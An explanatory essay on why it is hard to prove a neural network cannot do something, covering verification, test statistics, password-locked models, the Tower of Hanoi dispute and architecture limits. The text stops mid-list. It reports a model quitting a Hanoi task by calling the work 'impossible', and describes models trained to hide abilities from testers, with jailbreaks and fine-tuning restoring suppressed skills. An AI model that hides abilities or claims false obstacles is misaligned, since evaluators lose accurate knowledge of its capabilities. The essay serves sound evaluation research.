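# Why it is hard to prove that a neural network cannot do something, and how interpretability bears on such proofs

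## What it means to say that a network cannot do something

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. The language models behind chatbots and most programs that recognise images are neural networks. An incapability claim is a claim that, under specified conditions of use, a network never performs a specified task, or performs it less often than a specified rate. Theorists prove such claims about simplified networks, and companies argue for them about their products, usually to show that a model is too weak to carry out a harmful task.

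Researchers can show that a network can do a task by making it succeed, but to show that it cannot, they have to rule out success on every input, and often under every way of prompting, extending or retraining the network. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights and internal activity which algorithm it carries out. If researchers knew the algorithm, they might be able to deduce what the network never does without checking every input.

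### The parts of a network

A network is a stack of layers. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) specifies a layer by a matrix $A$ of weights, a list $b$ of constants (the biases) and an activation function $f$. The layer turns a list of numbers $x$ into $f(Ax+b)$, which becomes the input of the next layer. A common choice of $f$ is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function between layers, the whole stack would reduce to a single matrix multiplication plus a constant.

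The architecture is the fixed layout of the computation, meaning the number of layers, their widths and their activation functions. A trained network is an architecture with a particular set of learned weights. Bollig gives two tiny networks with the same architecture (two inputs, three ReLU units, one output, thirteen numbers to fill in). In the first, the three units compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$, and the output is the sum of the first two minus the last. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)=x_2$, the output is $\max(x_1-x_2,0)+x_2$, which is the larger of the two inputs. The second network has weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13, and its purpose is much harder to see. It turns (3, 2) into 3.049, (4, 9) into 9.026 and (4, 93) into 92.79.

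Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Most of the leading ones use an architecture by the name of the transformer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out its arithmetic. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer then adds two things to the vectors that reach it:

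$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ denotes the vectors entering layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ denotes those vectors after attention has added its output. Attention moves information between positions in the text. For each position, it computes a "query" vector, multiplies it with "key" vectors from other positions to get scores, turns the scores into proportions, and adds a mixture of "value" vectors in those proportions. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is a small network of the kind Bollig describes that processes each position separately.

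After the last layer comes one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, $z_1, z_2, \dots$, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The surrounding program picks a next token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the whole network again. Because of this loop, it matters whether a model is allowed to write out steps before its answer, which is called chain of thought. Each written step gives the network another pass through its layers and a place to keep intermediate results. Developers also wrap models in software that supplies tools such as a web browser or a memory, and they fine-tune models by training them further on chosen examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accordingly distinguishes a model (GPT-5) from a system built around it (ChatGPT), and a claim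 that the model cannot do something may be false of the system.

Nobody designs the algorithm that ends up in a network's weights. Researchers trained one small transformer to do modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) and only afterwards recognised that it used Fourier transforms. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which cites this case, describes recovering such algorithms as reverse engineering, which involves breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing it. The paper counts a network as understood when knowledge of its mechanisms lets someone predict its behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs", or reach some other practical goal. Interpretability therefore bears on claims that a network cannot do something, because those claims are predictions about arbitrary inputs.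 Barez and colleagues go further and list verifying the absence of a capability among the purposes for which mechanistic methods are most needed, since tests of behaviour can only confirm that a capability is present. They are right about tests, but theorems about a whole architecture and exhaustive computation on small networks can also prove absence, and neither needs an account of what the trained network is doing.

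### Capability and incapability as formulas

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey of open problems, found no agreed definition of a capability. As a result, according to the survey, researchers who tested for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, used different samples and came to different conclusions.

A definition that can support a proof needs a distribution $Q$ of task instances, a grader that passes or fails each answer, a set $U$ of permitted ways of using the network, and a threshold rate $\tau$. A way of use $u$ is a complete recipe: the wording of the prompt, the sampling settings, the allowance for chain of thought, any tools. Let $r(N,u)$ be the probability that network $N$, under recipe $u$, gives an answer that the grader passes, where the chance covers both the draw of an instance from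 $Q$ and the random choice of tokens. Then

$$\text{capable:}\quad \exists\, u\in U:\ r(N,u)\ge \tau$$

$$\text{incapable:}\quad \forall\, u\in U:\ r(N,u)< \tau$$

A network is capable if some permitted use of it reaches the threshold, and incapable if no permitted use does.

Whether Bollig's opaque network can do a task depends heavily on the ingredients. Let the task be to return the larger of two numbers, and let the threshold be success every time. If the grader demands the exact answer, the network fails on (3, 2). If the grader accepts errors up to 0.1 and both inputs are between 1 and 10, the network is capable of the task, because algebra on the weights shows that the error stays below 0.07. If the inputs may be any positive numbers, the network is not capable of it, because it misses by 0.21 on (4, 93). A larger fixed tolerance would not help, because when the second number is the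 larger the output is $0.9972\,x_2 - 0.0048\,x_1 + 0.07$, and the shortfall grows with $x_2$. At (4, 1000) it is about 2.75.

Some researchers define capability differently. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) averages a model's score over a distribution of prompts and queries, and counts a capability as present when the average stays above a baseline and survives small rewordings. Under this definition, a model that solves a task with only one prompt in a thousand would lack the capability. The definition suits a study of what ordinary users will see, but it suits a claim about danger poorly, since a determined user needs only one prompt that works. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it were to "try", so a refusal does not count as an inability. The formula with $\exists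 u$ treats refusals the same way, provided that $U$ contains some recipe under which the model does not refuse.

*Foundational Challenges* also discusses a definition based on the network's internals. Under this definition, a model can add if it contains a circuit (a part of the network that carries out a particular behaviour) for addition, even if no input ever activates it. A network with a dormant addition circuit would therefore be capable of addition under this definition but not under the formula. The difference matters in practice when someone trains the network further, because training might connect the dormant circuit to the output.

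$U$ should also exclude prompts that contain the answer, since they show nothing about the model. Fixing the recipe before drawing the instance keeps them out. The same survey gives a harder case, in which a model that can add will also multiply if the prompt explains at length how to build multiplication out of additions. The formula does not determine whether such a prompt reveals an ability or creates one, so whoever makes the claim has to state which prompts count.

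### Four claims that sound alike

"The network cannot do it" may mean any of the following.

| Claim | What it asserts | What it ranges over |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture claim | No weights of this architecture perform the task | All weights, under all permitted uses |
| Training claim | This training procedure will not find weights that do | All runs of the procedure, or nearly all |
| Network claim | This trained network does not | All permitted uses of one set of weights |
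| Full-elicitation claim | This trained network does not, even with tools, repeated sampling or further training | A wider set of uses, up to some budget |

Claims about an architecture concern expressivity, the set of functions it can compute under some choice of weights. Claims about training concern learnability, whether a given procedure finds the right weights with a feasible amount of data and computation. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance by any means.

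If the task, grader, threshold and permitted uses are fixed, an architecture claim implies the network claim for every network with that architecture. It also implies the training claim for every procedure, because there are no successful weights for a procedure to find. A training claim that covers every run implies the network claim for any network the procedure produces. If a theorem shows only that the procedure fails 99 times in 100, a particular network might be an exception. The reverse implications do not hold. For example, Bollig's opaque network does not return the exact maximum, but another set of weights in the same architecture does, so the network claim is true and the architecture claim is false.

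If a network cannot do something under full elicitation, it cannot do it in ordinary use either, since full elicitation includes the ordinary uses. But failure in ordinary use does not imply failure under full elicitation. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trained models to show a skill only when the prompt contained a password, and fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often brought the skill back.

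An architecture claim already covers fine-tuning, which changes the weights but normally not the layout. It may not cover tools or chain of thought. A theorem about what a transformer computes in a single pass does not apply to a transformer that writes a thousand intermediate tokens and runs again after each, or to one with a calculator. A full-elicitation claim with no limit on further training would imply the architecture claim, because unlimited retraining could in principle reach any weights. Every realistic full-elicitation claim therefore assumes some limit on training, even when nobody states it.

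Safety arguments tend to need the full-elicitation claim. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe, describes an "inability argument", which claims that the system could not cause unacceptable outcomes even if its developer published the weights and removed every restriction. In the standard form, a red team (people who play the attacker) works out how someone might cause harm with the system, then designs proxy tasks that the system could do if it were able to follow those plans. The system must fail these tasks even after fine-tuning on them. The argument also assumes that fine-tuning reliably brings out any ability the system has, that the system will not acquire the ability while in use, and that the red team is about as good as real users at finding harmful strategies. These assumptions are judgements about people and training methods, and no theorem supports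 them.

### One success against 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts

The recipe $u$ is a certificate for a capability claim, meaning evidence that lets someone check the claim without repeating the search for $u$. Finding $u$ may have taken months, but anyone can rerun it on a few hundred instances and count the passes. If the task is to produce one particular output, a single successful prompt proves the ability.

Incapability has no such witness, because the claim is about all the recipes at once. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and count only the prompts that are exactly 100 tokens long:

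$$50{,}000^{100} = 5^{100}\times 10^{400} \approx 10^{470}$$

A machine that had run a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than $10^{27}$. Each additional token multiplies the number of possible prompts by 50,000, and 100 tokens is a short paragraph. A claim about every prompt must also hold for gibberish, which makes up almost all of them.

Verification, which means proving by computation that a trained network has a stated property on every input in a stated set, is the direct attack on this problem. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) gives its usual form: for a network $f$, decide whether

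$$\forall x:\ P(x)\Rightarrow Q(f(x))$$

where $P$ picks out the inputs of interest and $Q$ is the property the output should have. For an incapability claim, $Q$ is "this output fails the task". The algorithm either finds a counterexample or concludes that there is none. It need not visit the inputs one by one to reach that conclusion. The algebra on Bollig's opaque network covered infinitely many pairs between 1 and 10 in a few lines, though for larger networks the cost of such reasoning climbs steeply.

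Without such a proof, people rely on tests, which can miss abilities. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that ensuring the absence of a capability is particularly challenging because results depend heavily on the test examples and on how the tester words the request. *Foundational Challenges* lists as an open question how to prove that a model lacks a capability without evaluating it on every possible input.

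### Never, rarely, and not within this budget

Softmax never gives exactly zero, since $e^{z}$ is positive for every finite $z$. If the program samples from the full distribution, every string of tokens has some probability after every prompt, so it is strictly false to say that the network never produces a given output. Even a network that ignored its input and gave each of 50,000 tokens equal probability would produce any chosen 100-token answer with probability of about $10^{-470}$. A claim of "never" makes sense if the program is deterministic and always takes the highest-scoring token, or if it discards improbable tokens before sampling. Otherwise, the claim has to say how often the output can occur.

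If a network does something once in a million attempts, ten million attempts would yield about ten successes. Testing can support the claim that the rate is lower than one in a million for one fixed recipe. If the true rate were one in a million, three million independent trials would all fail only about 5% of the time, so three million failures with no success would be decent evidence for a lower rate. But this evidence only bounds the average rate over the kind of instances the tester drew, so the tests could miss a rare prompt that works every time.

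Saying that a network cannot do something within a given budget means that doing it would take more effort than the budget allows. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, then $k$ independent tries include at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. At $p=10^{-6}$, this probability is 0.1% for a thousand tries and 63% for a million. If we call a model capable when the probability is at least one half, the same model is incapable for a user who can draw a thousand samples but capable for one who can draw a million, provided the user can recognise a correct answer.

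*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by the probability that a model solves them within a limit on computation. Tasks below a bound $\epsilon$ close to zero count as statistically impossible, tasks above a higher bound $\delta$ count as reliably solvable, and the ones in between form the frontier of what the model is learning. "Impossible" is too strong a word here, because a model with a small chance of solving a task may still solve it if someone can run enough attempts.

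### Writing the task down

A proof also needs a formal definition of the task, one that settles for every possible output whether it counts as a success. For "output the largest number" Bollig writes it in a line:

$$\forall x_1,\dots,x_m,y:\ N(x_1,\dots,x_m)=y \ \Rightarrow\ y=\max(x_1,\dots,x_m)$$

Saying that $y$ is the $\max$ of the inputs means that $y$ equals one of them and no input exceeds it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses the same kind of task, finding the largest of $K$ numbers, in its proofs about small one-layer transformers. Those are proofs of ability, because they give a lower bound on the network's accuracy.

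Nobody has a mathematical definition of "this picture shows a dog", and Bollig remarks that if we had one, we would probably not need the network. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) contrasts this with Alan Turing's proof that a program computed factorials, where mathematics supplied a definition to compare the program against. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) points out that people turn to machine learning because they cannot write the definition, but then need it to verify what they have trained.

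"Persuade a person" is even harder to define formally than the dog example. Whether a message succeeds depends on who receives it, what they believed beforehand and how much they trust the sender, so the grader cannot be a function of the output alone.

Verifiers mostly avoid the problem by proving narrower properties, such as that small changes to an image do not change its label, or that a loan decision does not depend on the applicant's gender. Neither property requires a definition of a dog or a good borrower. One could make a claim about persuasion formal by replacing the human judge with a program, such as a second network that scores how persuasive a text is. But a proof would then cover only the scores, and would not rule out a message that scored low and still persuaded people. The same objection applies to the proxy tasks in an inability argument.

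Inability is easier to prove than ability in one respect. A proof that a network fails only has to show that it doesn't meet some formal condition necessary for success, while a proof that it succeeds needs a condition that is sufficient. For example, a system that stops after 100 tokens cannot write a good 5,000-word short story, even though nobody can define a good one. Persuasion offers few such necessary conditions, even on length, since people have changed their minds over a single word.

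## Why failing a test does not show inability

Few real tasks come with a formal condition that a network provably fails to meet, so most claims that a working model cannot do something rest on failed tests. In July 2020, when outside users were first trying OpenAI's language model GPT-3, the pseudonymous writer Gwern warned that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to continue text, so a clumsy prompt tended to produce a clumsy continuation. Because the program picked tokens at random, each run also showed only one of many possible answers. Gwern wrote that in most cases where GPT-3 had seemed to fail, a different prompt or different sampling settings eventually worked.

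The maxim needs a qualification on each side. A single right answer to a question with four options proves little, because a blind guess succeeds a quarter of the time. Failed samples, for their part, do carry some evidence of absence. To get from "it failed our tests" to "it cannot", though, one has to assume all of the following:

- The test items had solutions, and the grader recognised every success.
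- The failures were not bad luck, so the success rate under the tested prompts really is low.
- No other permitted prompt or procedure would have done much better.
- The claim does not extend to uses that the testers left out, such as tools or further training.

### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose a model succeeds with probability $p$ each time someone runs it under a fixed recipe. The chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record of failure:

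$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model fails all $n$ independent trials, its success rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. This bound is 0.3% after 1,000 failed trials and about 11% after 25.

If a model fails a task a thousand times in a row, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, a user who made another thousand attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that user's chance below 1%, the tester must show that the success rate per attempt is below 0.001%, which takes about 300,000 failures without a success. In general, the tester needs about 300 times as many trials as the user makes attempts.

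The trials also have to be independent, and often they are not. If the program always takes the highest-scoring token, running the same prompt a thousand times counts as one trial. If a tester writes 100 prompts and samples each ten times, and success depends entirely on the prompt, the tester has only 100 independent trials, and up to 3% of prompts of that kind might work every time. The bound also applies only to prompts of that kind, while an attacker will search for any prompt that works.

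### Answers that a model ranks first and never gives

A low success rate also leaves open what the weights store. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that a model holds but does not express. They define knowledge by ranking. Take a question $q$, a set of plausible answers, and a scoring function $S$ that uses the model to rate how likely each answer is to be right. The model's knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer $a$ gets a higher score than the incorrect answer $\tilde a$:

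$$K_q = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (a,\tilde a) \text{ with } S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)}{\text{number of all pairs } (a,\tilde a)}$$

A score of 1 means perfect knowledge of the fact. $K$ measures external knowledge if $S$ can use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, and internal knowledge if $S$ can also use the vectors inside the network. The model has hidden knowledge when some internal scoring function gives a higher $K$ than every external one, by a statistically significant margin.

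The researchers tried three external functions: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model outputs "True" when a prompt asks whether the answer is correct. Their internal function was a probe, a simple linear classifier that predicts from one of the network's internal vectors whether the answer is right. They trained the probe on separate questions so that it could not learn the test facts. They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, had another language model grade them, and added the true answer if it had not come up.

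The probe did better for every model and every type of question. The relative gap averaged 40% and ranged across models from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of the questions, the probe scored the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. The share falls to 7.2% if we count only the questions where the model also gave the true answer a probability below 1%.

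One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same designation. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost zero, and "Volvo Buses" never appeared in the samples. Gemma's generation probabilities ranked the right answer above the wrong one in only three of the eight pairs, while the probe did so in all eight.

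The experiment is consistent with the $3/n$ bound, because the models almost never produced these answers. But it shows that a model can fail to produce an answer without lacking the information. The result is weaker evidence about what a user could obtain, since the probe can only pick out a right answer from the candidates it is given. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the model's own 1,000 samples, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have reached 32.0% if the missing right answers had been among the candidates.

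The size of the gap is also uncertain. The definition compares the probe with every possible external function, but the study tried only three. Llama's gap was small largely because the True-or-False prompt worked well on it, so a better prompt of that sort might shrink the gap for the other models too. The study used one wording per question and tested no model above nine billion parameters.

### Skills behind a password

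One way to find out how much a tester can miss by using the wrong prompt is to test a model with a deliberately hidden ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) hid abilities behind passwords. The researchers fine-tuned models of about seven billion parameters to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained the password and a much weaker one when it did not. A tester without the password would see only the weak model's performance, no matter how many times they sampled.

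The researchers then tried to recover the skills by fine-tuning, without using the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because each one carries little information. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others, including some locked with different passwords. When the testers had no good demonstrations but could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning (training that rewards the better attempts) often also worked, provided the model's first attempts were not too poor.

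In other cases, demonstrations restored only part of the performance. Those from a weaker model fell short however many the researchers used, and even good ones left a large gap when the task was to explain bugs in code. This is a problem for testing whether a model has abilities beyond those of human experts, because nobody can write the demonstrations.

How the ability was hidden also matters. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues built a stronger lock using circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts the internal activity behind a behaviour. Better prompts still recovered the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it for writing code. Both locks are artificial, and an ability hidden for other reasons might be easier or harder to reach.

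Password-locked models are perhaps most useful as a positive control. Before a testing team reports that a model lacks an ability, somebody could give the team a copy with a planted skill and see whether they find it. If they miss it, their failure to find an ability in the original model is little evidence that the ability is absent. If they find it, that is some evidence that their methods work, at least against that kind of hiding.

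### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple started a much-discussed argument from failure with *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, on four puzzles that can be made larger step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver uses three pegs to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution has $2^n-1$ moves. In River Crossing, $n$ actors and their $n$ agents cross in a boat that holds $k$ people, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there.

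The models had to list every move in a single response, without tools and within 64,000 tokens, and a simulator checked each move. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain puzzle size, which differed between models. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five disks (31 moves) almost every time but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had tokens left. The researchers suggested that current methods might be facing fundamental barriers to general reasoning. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, described the result as a heavy setback for language models but acknowledged that many people also make mistakes with eight disks.

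Some of the models' recorded failures on River Crossing were on puzzles that have no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) shows that a puzzle with $n$ pairs and a boat that holds $k$ people is solvable exactly when $k\ge 4$ or $n\le 2k-1$. The Apple team had used a boat for three with six or more pairs, which is impossible because $2\cdot 3-1=5$, and the grader counted these puzzles as failures. Lawsen (2025) made the same point in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus. According to The Decoder, Lawsen later said that the reply was a joke full of errors, but the objection about the boat is sound. The revised Apple paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. It points out that the models were already failing at three pairs, which is solvable, so removing the impossible puzzles does not change the main result.

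Lawsen also objected that the answers were too long for the models to write out. At about ten tokens a move, 12 disks need around 41,000 tokens and 13 need 82,000, which exceeds the output limit. As Lawsen conceded, the limit cannot explain failures at eight disks, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks in their revision. They add that with ten disks, the first wrong move typically came within the first hundred or so of the 1,023 moves required. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), a follow-up with Claude and DeepSeek models, also reports a set of Hanoi runs in which no output was cut short.

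A model may still give up long before it reaches a limit. When Goedecke, a software engineer, gave DeepSeek-R1 the ten-disk puzzle, the model soon wrote in its chain of thought that "generating all those moves manually is impossible" and started looking for a shortcut. Like a refusal, such a run gives little evidence about whether the model could have listed the moves.

Small errors that add up can also look like a collapse. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that slight inaccuracies in attention accumulate over a long, repetitive task until they tip the model into a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate $r$ and the number $q$ of directions in which the error can plausibly go. For $q=2$ and a task of length $c$ it reduces to

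$$a = 1-e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

If $r=0.0001$, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves, so on a graph of accuracy against the number of disks, accuracy would drop from 98% to 6% over three disks. The drop would look abrupt even though the underlying noise had not changed.

Raju and Netrapalli checked the formula on eight tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in most cases, deviated in some and failed completely in one. It would also explain why giving the models the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help, which surprised the Apple team. If the models go wrong in carrying out the steps, telling them the steps should make little difference. Some of Apple's data fit the formula less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move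 100 with ten, and noise that builds up steadily along an answer does not obviously produce that pattern.

The verdict changes altogether when the permitted uses change. Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though from too few trials for firm statistics. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did without such a program. They split the task into single moves, gave each move to a fresh call of a language model, and kept sampling until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of any other. They also threw out malformed answers, which tend to go with wrong ones. If each call is right with probability $p$ and all the wrong answers agree (the worst case), the vote picks the right move with probability

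$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Twenty disks need 1,048,575 moves. With $p=0.99$ and no voting, the chance of making them all correctly is effectively zero. Requiring a lead of three votes raises it to about 34%, and a lead of four to about 99%. The actual system solved a task of more than a million steps without an error, and fairly small models without long chains of thought were good enough. This shows that the models can execute a long plan, but humans had divided the task into steps, so it leaves open whether the models can devise one.

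Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded tools because they wanted to measure reasoning rather than the ability to obtain an answer. They compare this rule to a maths exam that forbids software. The choice is reasonable, but it limits the result to what certain models did in one response without help, which does not show that language models cannot solve the puzzle. Even the narrower claim is statistically uncertain, since the team analysed 25 samples per model at each size, and no successes in 25 is compatible with a success rate of up to 11%.

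Newer models can solve some harder puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty, again without tools. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, both from late 2025, performed well at every level of River Crossing, the kind of puzzle Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed at three pairs. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions) up to the sixth level. Performance still dropped sharply on other puzzles. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded at the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, and no model passed the fifth level of a puzzle about measuring water with jugs.

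Utsho and colleagues take the drops as a sign that models use brittle shortcuts instead of real algorithms. But GPT-5 Pro failed the fourth level of Hanoi, which has a short, well-known algorithm, while solving much harder logic problems, so the failure probably has more to do with long outputs than with reasoning in general. Their category of "collapse" also includes answers that were incomplete when the token budget ran out, which makes it difficult to distinguish failures of reasoning from failures caused by output length.

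### Further training as a permitted use

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, so a claim that a published model cannot do something has to cover what it could do after more training. Developers have two main ways to make such a claim more plausible. They can try to remove the ability from a finished model (called unlearning), or keep the relevant material out of the training data.

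*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes a growing body of work indicating that many unlearning methods only hide an ability, and that jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, can often bring it back. Fine-tuning also tends to restore hidden abilities. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) notes that methods applied after the main training had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of fine-tuning by an attacker.

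*Deep Ignorance* tested the alternative of filtering the training data. It compared several models of 6.9 billion parameters trained from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text that could help someone make a biological weapon. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and a classifier decided which to drop. The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated tasks. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models protected by existing methods could withstand.

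The amount of training it takes to restore an ability is evidence about whether the ability was there already. One worked example cannot teach a model to program, so when a single demonstration restored the coding skill of a password-locked model, the skill must have been in the weights. A model that needed three hundred million tokens of training would be learning the subject rather than recovering it. Between these extremes, it is often unclear whether fine-tuning has uncovered an old ability or created a new one. The distinction may not matter for a claim about danger, because the attacker ends up with the ability either way, and what matters is how many resources that takes.

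Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in its prompt, however well the model resists fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use such information, for instance when a search tool had retrieved it. The models lacked the facts but could reason with them once they were supplied. Filtering is therefore much stronger evidence of incapability for a model on its own than for the same model with a web browser.

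### How developers argue inability in practice

The inability argument in a safety case uses a red team's proxy tasks to stand in for the real harm, and it depends on every assumption listed above. The evidence supports some better than others. Testers can reduce the role of luck by running more trials, and check the grader by solving the tasks themselves. Fine-tuning on good demonstrations is a fairly strong answer to the worry about prompts, at least for tasks that humans can demonstrate. Uses outside the test are harder to deal with. According to the password-locked work, fine-tuning a model does not reveal what it would gain from tools, from software that runs it as an agent, or from a training run large enough to teach it something new. Each of these needs its own test, and people keep inventing tools after testing ends.

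Some developers have responded by taking precautions without waiting for proof that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not concluded that the model could do this. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

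Both companies put the burden of proof on the claim of inability. This is right if missing a dangerous ability is worse than guarding against one that is absent, but it means they may restrict a harmless model. Once a developer stops claiming that a model is unable to do harm, the case for releasing it depends on the safeguards, and attackers can search for a way past those just as they search for a prompt that works.

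## Limits that follow from the architecture alone

Testers can try only some prompts and some further training, whereas a theorem about an architecture, called an expressivity theorem, covers every setting of the weights. The best-known example takes only four inequalities to prove.

### One threshold unit and XOR

A threshold unit, the building block of early neural networks, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. It outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold $t$, and 0 otherwise. Exclusive or (XOR) is the task of outputting 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. To compute it, a unit with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ would have to satisfy one inequality for each possible input:

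$$
\begin{aligned}
(0,0)\to 0:&\quad 0\le t\\
(1,0)\to 1:&\quad w_1>t\\
(0,1)\to 1:&\quad w_2>t\\
(1,1)\to 0:&\quad w_1+w_2\le t
\end{aligned}
$$

Adding the two middle lines gives $w_1+w_2>2t$. Since $t$ is not negative, $2t\ge t$, so $w_1+w_2>t$, which contradicts the last line. Therefore no choice of weights works, regardless of the training method.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made arguments of this kind famous in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Their main theorems apply to a larger class of networks, in which the unit's inputs come from detectors that each cover part of an image. They proved, for example, that such a network can tell whether the number of black pixels is odd only if at least one detector covers the whole image.

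These theorems concern networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. Three threshold units in two layers are enough to compute XOR. The first outputs 1 if $x_1+x_2>0.5$, the second outputs 1 if $x_1+x_2>1.5$, and the third outputs 1 if the first result minus the second exceeds 0.5. Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers add power, but their intuitive judgement was that the extension would be "sterile", and they wrote that someone should confirm or reject this. Many readers thought the book had proved that neural networks in general were limited. The book became the usual explanation for the field's decline in the 1970s, although historians disagree about how much it contributed. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams popularised a way to train networks with several layers, and XOR was one of their examples. The theorem was correct, but it covered all possible weights for only one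 architecture, and people had applied it to others.

### A transformer as a shallow circuit

For transformers, the main results come from circuit complexity. A circuit here is a loop-free arrangement of logic gates, not the kind of circuit that interpretability researchers look for. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Because each circuit handles inputs of only one length, theorists study families with one circuit for each input length $n$ and ask how size and depth grow with $n$.

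A threshold gate counts how many of its input bits are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number $k$. AND, OR and NOT are special cases. The class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the tasks that circuits of threshold gates can do in constant depth, with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length $n$. Theorists usually also require uniformity, which means that one simple program generates the circuits for all input lengths. Without it, the circuits could have answers built in that no program could compute.

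Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer can solve only $\mathsf{TC}^0$ tasks in one pass if it has a fixed number of layers and its numbers have at most a constant multiple of $\log n$ bits, where $n$ is the input length.

1. The vector at each position has a fixed number of entries, so it takes up at most $C\log_2 n$ bits for some constant $C$, and can have at most $n^C$ different values.
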